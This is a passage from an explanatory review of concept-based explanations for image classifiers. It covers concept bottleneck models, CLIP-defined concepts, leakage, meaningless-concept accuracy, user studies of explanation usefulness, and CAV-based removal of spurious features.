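Here $L_Y$ penalises errors in the class $y_i$, $L_{C_j}$ penalises errors in the label $c_{ij}$ for concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept losses. For birds, $\lambda$ was 0.01. If the class loss is 0.5 and the concept losses add up to 10, the concepts contribute only 0.1 to the total of 0.6, so training does little to reduce concept errors. Sequential training trains $g$ to predict the concepts first, then trains $f$ on $g$'s predictions. Independent training trains $f$ on the true concept labels.

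If $f$ is linear, its weights serve as importance scores. If "red beak" has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 2, it adds 1.8 to the class's logit. As in ProtoPNet, the logit is the sum of these contributions, apart from a constant.

The joint model misclassified 19.9 per cent of the birds, compared with 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network and about 24 per cent for the other two bottleneck models. On the X-rays, all three bottleneck models did about as well as the ordinary network.

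The bottleneck models predicted about 97 per cent of the bird attributes correctly, compared with 91 per cent for linear classifiers trained on an ordinary network's activations, which are similar to those in TCAV. Training with labels therefore seems to help with attributes, which methods based on images often capture poorly. However, the original labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the attributes that most photographs of that species had. A bird can therefore be labelled "black wings" even if its wings are hidden, and a network can get the label right by recognising the species.

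### Concepts defined by words

CLIP makes it possible to define a concept without labelling any images. It has one network for images and one for text, trained on captioned images so that an image and its caption get similar vectors, called embeddings. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, score concept $i$ by the cosine similarity between the image's embedding $V$ and the embedding $T_i$ of the concept's name:

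$$s_i = \cos(V, T_i).$$

For example, if the image's embedding is (0.6, 0.8) and the embedding of "striped" is (0.8, 0.6), the score is 0.96.

Post-hoc bottleneck models usually measure concepts with CAVs, but for CLIP they can use a word's embedding as the direction instead. Label-free models also get the list of concepts automatically. LF-CBM uses a language model to describe each class, then trains a linear layer on top of any image network to reproduce CLIP's scores for those descriptions (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, *VLG-CBM*, 2024). Another method, LaBo, uses CLIP's scores directly.

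Concept lists written by language models can include strange entries. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) found "loud, rasping voice" and "a Mohs hardness of 10", a measure for minerals, among the concepts for bird photographs. General lists prepared in advance may work better. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), models using them were two to three percentage points more accurate than models using lists written by language models.

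Srivastava and colleagues use an object detector to look for each concept in the training images and drop any concept it never finds. They then train the concept layer on the detector's labels, partly using crops of the regions it marked, so pieces of images are again a source of the concepts' meaning. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that such methods can't capture abstract concepts or relations.

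### Splitting an embedding into named concepts

Some recent methods describe an image's embedding as a mixture of words without training a classifier for a particular set of classes. SpLiCE looks for a few words whose embeddings add up to the image's embedding $z$. In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) write its objective as

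$$\min_{w}\ \lVert z - w^{\top}C \rVert^2 + \lVert w \rVert_1,$$

where each row of $C$ is the embedding of a word and $w$ contains the weights. The second term adds up the absolute weights, which pushes most of them to zero.

Peirone and colleagues argue that image and text embeddings are arranged too differently for an exact match. Their method, GRACE, instead trains the mixtures so that images keep roughly the same similarities to one another. CLIP classified 61.9 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly using the original embeddings, 48.0 per cent using those rebuilt by GRACE, and 42.9 per cent using those rebuilt by SpLiCE. The rebuilt embeddings changed CLIP's prediction for 40 per cent of images with GRACE and 49 per cent with SpLiCE.

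Readers also have to interpret the words. GRACE's strongest concept for rickshaws was "tokyo", and it also returned "casio g" for digital clocks and oscilloscopes. Peirone and colleagues present such matches as a way to find biases, but "casio g" seems to stand for digital displays in general.

A method can also find concepts first and name them afterwards. *ConceptScope* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2025) trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations, then uses a language model to describe the images that activate each direction most strongly. The vocabulary doesn't limit which directions the autoencoder finds, but each name is a guess from examples, as in ACE.

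### Does a concept depend on the right part of the image?

Sinha and Zhang choose learned concepts over concepts defined by images, but their survey lists "limited semantic understanding" among the main weaknesses of concept bottleneck models. The survey cites two tests of whether a named concept depends on the part it describes.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues drew saliency maps for individual bird concepts. With both joint and independent training, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. The researchers caution that saliency methods may not suit bottleneck models, so the maps alone are not conclusive.

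In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested the models more directly by blacking out parts of the image. If the value for "tail colour" depends on the tail, hiding the tail should change that value much more than hiding another part. The table shows the average change in a concept's value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Images and model | Concept's own region hidden | Another concept's region hidden |
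|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes, ordinary bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Everyday scenes, ordinary bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Birds, ordinary bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds, label-free bottleneck | 0.053 | 0.052 |

For birds, it made almost no difference which part was hidden. In one example, the model still predicted the tail's colour after the tail was hidden, and Raman and colleagues think it inferred the colour from the head or body. That inference can be reasonable, but a reader of the explanation would wrongly conclude that the tail itself had influenced the classification.

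Black patches are unlike the images the network was trained on, which may affect the exact figures, but this applies to both columns. The training data probably explain much of the result. In the pictures of shapes, the shape in one place gave no information about the shape in another, whereas one part of a bird helps predict the others. Training on more varied combinations of concepts also made each concept's value depend less on the rest of the image. But even with the simple shapes, the researchers could completely change a concept's value with carefully chosen changes outside its region.

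Post-hoc models had similar problems. Aysel and colleagues found that the most important concept was present in just 55 per cent of the photographs of correctly classified birds. For an American redstart, which has a black throat, the most important concept was "white throat". Some of these cases may be legitimate, because a negative concept value multiplied by a negative weight raises the logit. But the explanation should then be "no white throat".

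When the highlighted region of a top concept's heatmap took up a twelfth of the image, it covered the centre of the correct body part 13 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent for a randomly placed region of that size. When the region took up half of the image, it covered the centre 59 per cent of the time.

### Leakage

A concept's predicted value can also carry information about the class that isn't part of the concept itself, a problem called leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, then trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true labels were always "no", so they couldn't help distinguish odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network that saw only the two predicted probabilities distinguished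 them with 69 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The probabilities were informative because they were not all exactly zero. A 9 may look slightly more like a 4 than a 2 does, so it gets a slightly higher probability of being a 4. The second network can use these small differences. This leakage occurred even though the first network learned its concepts without being trained on the task, so sequential training doesn't prevent it.

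Joint training can greatly increase the extra information that a predicted concept value carries. Margeloiu and colleagues trained models to grade arthritis from a single concept, trying each of the ten in turn. Predicting the grade from the concept's true value gave a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 grades. The joint models' errors were only 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts, so the single value must have carried a lot of information besides its concept. With sequential training, the errors were close to those from the true values.

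Leakage makes the weights misleading as importance scores. A large weight on "bone spur" may reflect the spur itself or other information encoded in the concept's value.

Rounding each value to yes or no removes the small differences. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding brought accuracy back to about 50 per cent on artificial data whose concepts carried no information about the class. Sinha and Zhang write that Mahinpei and colleagues found more leakage with yes-or-no values than with graded ones, but Mahinpei and colleagues themselves attribute the problems they observed to the flexibility of graded values. They do warn that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can still carry more information than one might expect.

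*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a different remedy. An ordinary model only has to predict the concept from its value. The proposed model must also predict the value from the concept, which discourages it from storing other information in the value.

### Random words

A classifier can be accurate even when its concepts are meaningless, if it has enough of them. Yan, Wang and colleagues classified 200 bird species using phrases of one to five random English words as concepts. With 512 concepts, the random phrases worked as well as attributes written by the language model GPT-3. Accuracy was nearly as good with 256 random phrases but dropped sharply with 64.

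This follows from simple algebra. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the best logit for a class is $3z_1 + z_2$. Two arbitrary words might give the scores $c_1 = z_1 + z_2$ and $c_2 = z_1 - z_2$. The final layer can then compute $2c_1 + c_2$, which equals $3z_1 + z_2$. The scores therefore preserve all the information in the embedding, regardless of what the words mean.

Srivastava and colleagues proved a general version. Take an embedding with $d$ numbers and a linear classifier with weights $w$. If a second linear classifier sees only $k$ random weighted sums of those numbers, the expected squared difference between the two logits is at most

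$$\lambda_{\max}\Big(1-\frac{k}{d}\Big)\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad \text{for } k<d,$$

and zero for $k \ge d$. Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the embedding in any direction. With $d = 512$, the limit falls by only an eighth for 64 concepts, by half for 256 and to zero for 512, which fits the bird results. The theorem shows that good accuracy is no evidence that the concepts are meaningful. Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare models when each decision uses only a few concepts, such as five.

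Tapli and colleagues got more than 85 per cent accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes using random strings of letters or terms from Roman law as concepts. They then added a step between the embedding and the concepts that replaces negative numbers with zero, so that the layers no longer reduce to a single linear one. With this change, using irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points, to roughly 60 per cent. Guessing would give 1 per cent, so even this model passes a lot of information through concepts with meaningless names.

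They also propose checking, before training, whether a few concepts stand out clearly for each image. They measure this by the entropy for the 100 highest-scoring concepts, which is at most 4.61 and is lower when fewer concepts stand out. For ImageNet, the entropy was 3.66 with sensible concepts and 4.50 with Roman law concepts. For birds, the gap was much smaller, at 4.31 against 4.49, even though people had chosen the attributes used as sensible concepts.

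### What each approach costs

Labelling images takes a lot of work. Marking 112 attributes in each of the 11,788 bird photographs takes about 1.3 million decisions, while TCAV can work with a few dozen images per concept. Labels also don't remove sampling bias, because the labelled photographs determine which attributes occur together.

Specifying a concept in words takes almost no work, but the words' meaning depends on the captioned images that trained CLIP, which the user usually can't inspect. A fixed vocabulary may also lack concepts that a classifier needs. When Peirone and colleagues applied GRACE to flower species, using a vocabulary from ImageNet captions, accuracy fell from 63 per cent with the original embeddings to 32 per cent. GRACE had also been trained only on ImageNet, so the vocabulary may not be the only cause.

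A bottleneck can also reduce accuracy. With a ResNet-50, the non-linear model by Tapli and colleagues reached 85.5 per cent on the 100 ImageNet classes, compared with 91.3 per cent for a linear classifier on the same embeddings. With the best combination of newer networks, the gap was 0.4 percentage points.

The larger drawback is that a bottleneck model replaces the original classifier. Its weights describe how the new model makes predictions, even if it reuses most of the old network. A bottleneck model therefore can't show a hospital why its existing X-ray classifier makes a certain error, because the new model may make different errors. The hospital could apply TCAV to the existing classifier without changing it, though the results would still depend on the images that define the concept.

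## Do concept explanations help people understand or correct a classifier?

People can usually tell what the examples of an ACE concept have in common, but that doesn't show they have learned anything about the classifier. Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its output for a new image, or notice when it gives the right answer for the wrong reason.

### How many concepts can people handle?

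For *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided them into four groups. Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which concepts were present in each of ten photographs. The study interface used these marks to calculate scores for four kinds of scene, and participants picked the scene they thought the classifier had predicted. The fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example photographs that the classifier had assigned to each scene.

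| Explanation | Median time per photograph (seconds) | Concepts in the photograph recognised (%) | Correct predictions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 | 71.7 | 64.8 |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 | 56.8 | 63.6 |
| Example photographs | 11.6 | – | 60.0 |

Guessing would be correct 25 per cent of the time. For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the scene with the highest score matched the classifier's prediction. The researchers chose photographs for which marking every concept correctly would always give the predicted scene, so all the errors came from people missing concepts or seeing ones that weren't there. Even so, concepts beat example photographs by less than five percentage points. Individual results varied so widely (standard deviations of 24 and 30 points) that a gap of this size could easily arise by chance in groups of about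 30.

Participants also saw how often explanations of each length matched the classifier, then chose how many concepts they preferred. Given five options, 82 per cent chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6 per cent chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32, far fewer than the 1,197 that NetDissect draws on. This limit reflects people's preferences more than their abilities, because predictions were about equally accurate with 8 and 32 concepts and nobody tried the task with more. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

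Software could also look for the concepts in the image for the user. The mock-ups in *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) cross out concepts that are absent from the image. When the user points at one that is present, a dot shows where it is.

### Can people predict what the classifier will do?

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested saliency maps on 1,150 people. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, a map for each image. They then predicted its output for seven new images without maps, so a map couldn't simply give the answer away. The researchers measured usefulness as

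$$\text{Utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training with explanations}}{\text{accuracy after training without explanations}}.$$

In one task, the classifier told huskies from wolves partly by backgrounds such as snow. In the last round, people trained with Grad-CAM maps predicted its output with 84.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 62.9 per cent for people trained without maps, a utility (the ratio of the two accuracies) of 1.34. Maps also helped with leaves from two plant families, where the best utility over all rounds was 1.13. No kind of map helped with two species of fox that the classifier often confused.

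Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps failed because the highlighted regions of the two foxes looked very similar, and a map doesn't show which feature of a region matters. Concept explanations are meant to supply that information. Fel and colleagues ran the same three tests with CRAFT and concluded that it was useful to people. *Sparks of Explainability* describes an extra condition in which participants saw only the concepts, without maps for individual images.

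The saliency study also gives a reason not to choose methods by deletion tests alone. In the two tasks where maps helped, some of the methods that did best in deletion tests were the least useful to people.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) included prototypes among the explanations it tested. Its 19 studies had 50 participants each and mostly used bird photographs. In one task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the correct one. The studies hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

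| Method | Correct predictions believed (%) | Wrong predictions believed (%) | Correct class picked from four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. The last column covers only birds that the classifier had identified correctly. For misclassified birds, people's accuracy with Grad-CAM fell to 26.4 per cent, about the same as guessing. The researchers didn't test prototypes on misclassified birds in this task.

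The prototype results depend on how Kim, Meister and colleagues simplified the explanations. They left out most of ProtoPNet's numbers and asked people to make only the last two of ProtoTree's decisions, of which there can be ten. Davoodi and colleagues object that this hides the values the networks use to classify. But the full explanations might not have worked better, since the full ProtoTree explanations overwhelmed people in pilot tests.

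Participants still valued explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was at least 6 percentage points more accurate, or 11 points for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

### Do people notice when a concept doesn't fit?

In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) showed 33 people a simulated AI's decisions about whether someone near a railway was in danger. Each decision came with five image snippets that supposedly showed what the AI had detected. Participants rated how well the AI had performed, from 0 to 100. The table gives the snippets for one photograph, of a person walking on the tracks, and the average ratings across all six kinds of situation.

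| Type of concept | What the snippets show | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | People on tracks, walking or standing | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation | People walking in various places | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in blue jeans | 31.9 |

Müller expected people to rate the generalisation as highly as the precise concept, because an AI that groups everyone on the tracks together has identified what makes the situation dangerous. Instead, people rated it no differently from a concept that consistently showed the wrong action. But they objected when the snippets no longer showed the relation to the tracks.

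Two other results matter for finding faults. When the snippets shared only a surface feature such as clothing, only 42 per cent of participants' descriptions mentioned a feature of that kind, and some people wrote "person". Participants also rated irrelevant concepts higher when they agreed with the verdict (44 to 51 points) than precise concepts when they disagreed (33 to 41). They seem to have cared more about whether the answer was right than about the reason for it. However, the instructions let them weigh the two as they liked, and Müller had made up the explanations by hand.

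### Testing for a suspected flaw

People often use concept explanations to look for features that a classifier uses but shouldn't, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. A classifier that relies on the tag can look accurate in testing and then fail at another hospital.

Medical studies have more often used TCAV to check whether classifiers use legitimate features. In *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2020), Lucieri, Malik and colleagues applied it to a network that distinguishes moles, melanomas and a type of harmless growth. The concept and comparison images were both skin photographs. They trained 20 CAVs for each medical sign and compared the scores with those of 50 random CAVs.

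With a collection of 823 photographs, the scores largely agreed with dermatologists' criteria. A regular network of pigment raised the logit for "mole", while irregular dots and a blue-white veil lowered the "mole" logit and raised the "melanoma" logit. With a smaller set of 200, many of the linear classifiers did little better than the random baseline, and the researchers left out signs that the classifiers recognised with less than 55 per cent accuracy.

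The agreement is encouraging, but poor CAVs also produced plausible scores in the melanoma experiment by Nicolson and colleagues. Lucieri and colleagues tested only signs that doctors already use, so their scores could not have shown whether the network also relied on something else, such as rulers in the photographs.

Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, one for bone shape and one for a hospital tag. The gradient of the logit is (1, 0) in a sound network and (1, 5) in a faulty one. The CAV for bone shape is (1, 0), so the concept sensitivity is 1 in both networks. Only the CAV for the tag, (0, 1), distinguishes them, with sensitivities of 0 in the sound network and 5 in the faulty one. But computing that CAV requires pictures of tags, which people are unlikely to collect unless they already suspect that tags matter.

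Adebayo and colleagues found the same problem in trained networks. In their user study, they warned one group of participants which irrelevant signals to look for. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These were the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
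|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

With TCAV, the warning lowered the ratings of both the faulty and the non-faulty network, so the difference between their ratings was one point with or without the warning.

In these experiments, TCAV scores did not wrongly suggest that networks relied on irrelevant signals they had ignored, whereas saliency maps often highlighted a tag that the network did not use. TCAV can still give false alarms, as the microscope-lens experiment by Rane and colleagues showed.

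### Finding a flaw that nobody suspects

Automatic extraction could help here, as it did when ACE found that jerseys mattered for "basketball". Lucieri and colleagues also hoped automatic methods would reveal unexpected biases, but they considered ACE unsuitable for skin photographs because the signs overlap and can't be separated.

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether extracted concepts help people find a classifier's biases. They generated pictures of two invented animals that differ in the position of their legs. The animals' colour and the shape of their body blocks were also linked to the class, while background and posture were not. When the researchers changed one attribute at a time, moving the legs reversed 42 per cent of the network's predictions and changing the colour reversed 7 per cent.

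The researchers assigned 240 people to three groups. One group saw only images sorted by the network's logit. Another saw counterfactuals, which are images altered step by step to change the prediction. The third saw concepts extracted with a version of ICE. Each person judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. The researchers analysed 192 valid responses.

| What people saw | All attributes correct (%) | Legs correct (%) | Colour correct (%) | Background correct (%) |
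|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted images | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 95.8 |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 79.0 |
| Extracted concepts | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 18.6 |

The first column is the average accuracy over the five attributes. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the concepts misled people. About four in five thought the background mattered, while fewer than half recognised that the legs did. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted on its own, but the highlighted region often covered the whole animal, including its colour, shape and legs. Extracted concepts can therefore have the same weakness as saliency maps when people have to work out what the concepts mean from highlighted regions.

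This was a hard test for ICE. Sixt and colleagues designed the attributes to overlap, and the five concepts they showed were only weakly correlated with the logit (0.21 to 0.34). They also had to replace NMF with a factorisation that allows negative numbers, because the network's activations included them. Extracted concepts may work better when the classifier wrongly relies on a separate part of the image, such as the snow behind a wolf.

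*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the idea that explanations can't reveal unknown flaws and proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation reveal them. But people may not notice a flaw even when an explanation contains evidence of it. If a method extracts the concept behind the flaw, someone still has to realise that the classifier shouldn't use that concept.

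### Removing a flaw

Researchers can use a CAV for an unwanted feature to correct the network. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared two CAV-based correction methods with three other methods.

P-ClArC changes the activation $a$ so that every image appears to contain the same amount of the feature:

$$a' = a - (a\cdot v)\,v + (z\cdot v)\,v.$$

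Here $v$ is the CAV, and $z$ is the average activation of images without the feature. If $v$ is (0.6, 0.8), $a$ is (2, 1) and $z\cdot v$ is 0.5, the activation's component along the CAV falls from 2 to 0.5, and the new activation is (1.1, −0.2). The correction affects all images and classes, so it can also remove useful information that lies in the same direction.

RR-ClArC retrains the network instead, with a penalty based on the square of the concept sensitivity. Users can limit the penalty to the classes where the feature is a problem. Both methods depend on an accurate CAV. In the timestamp experiment by Pahde and colleagues, the improvement was small or large depending on how they fitted the CAV.

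Delzer and Bender made the task realistic by using little training data and a strong correlation between the unwanted feature and the class, both in training and in the validation images used to choose settings. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the two other methods, but CFKD, which uses counterfactuals instead of CAVs, was the most consistent. Bender helped develop CFKD, so an independent comparison would be useful.

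The CAV methods also need labels showing which images contain the unwanted feature. The researchers tried to get these automatically with SpRAy, which groups similar saliency maps so that a person can look for suspicious patterns. It worked poorly when features were complex or when very few images broke the correlation. Those images were also scarce in the validation data, which made it hard to choose good settings or tell whether a correction had worked.

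CFKD doesn't need such labels. It alters each training image until the network changes its prediction, then asks an expert whether the image really shows the other class. If it doesn't, the altered image joins the training data with its original label. For example, if a network recognises smiles by a watermark, CFKD may strengthen the watermark on an unsmiling face, and the expert only has to say that the person still isn't smiling. The expert doesn't need to suspect the watermark beforehand. In large experiments, a model without the bias can take the expert's place. The method is harder to use with many classes, because it needs separate altered images for each change from one class to another.
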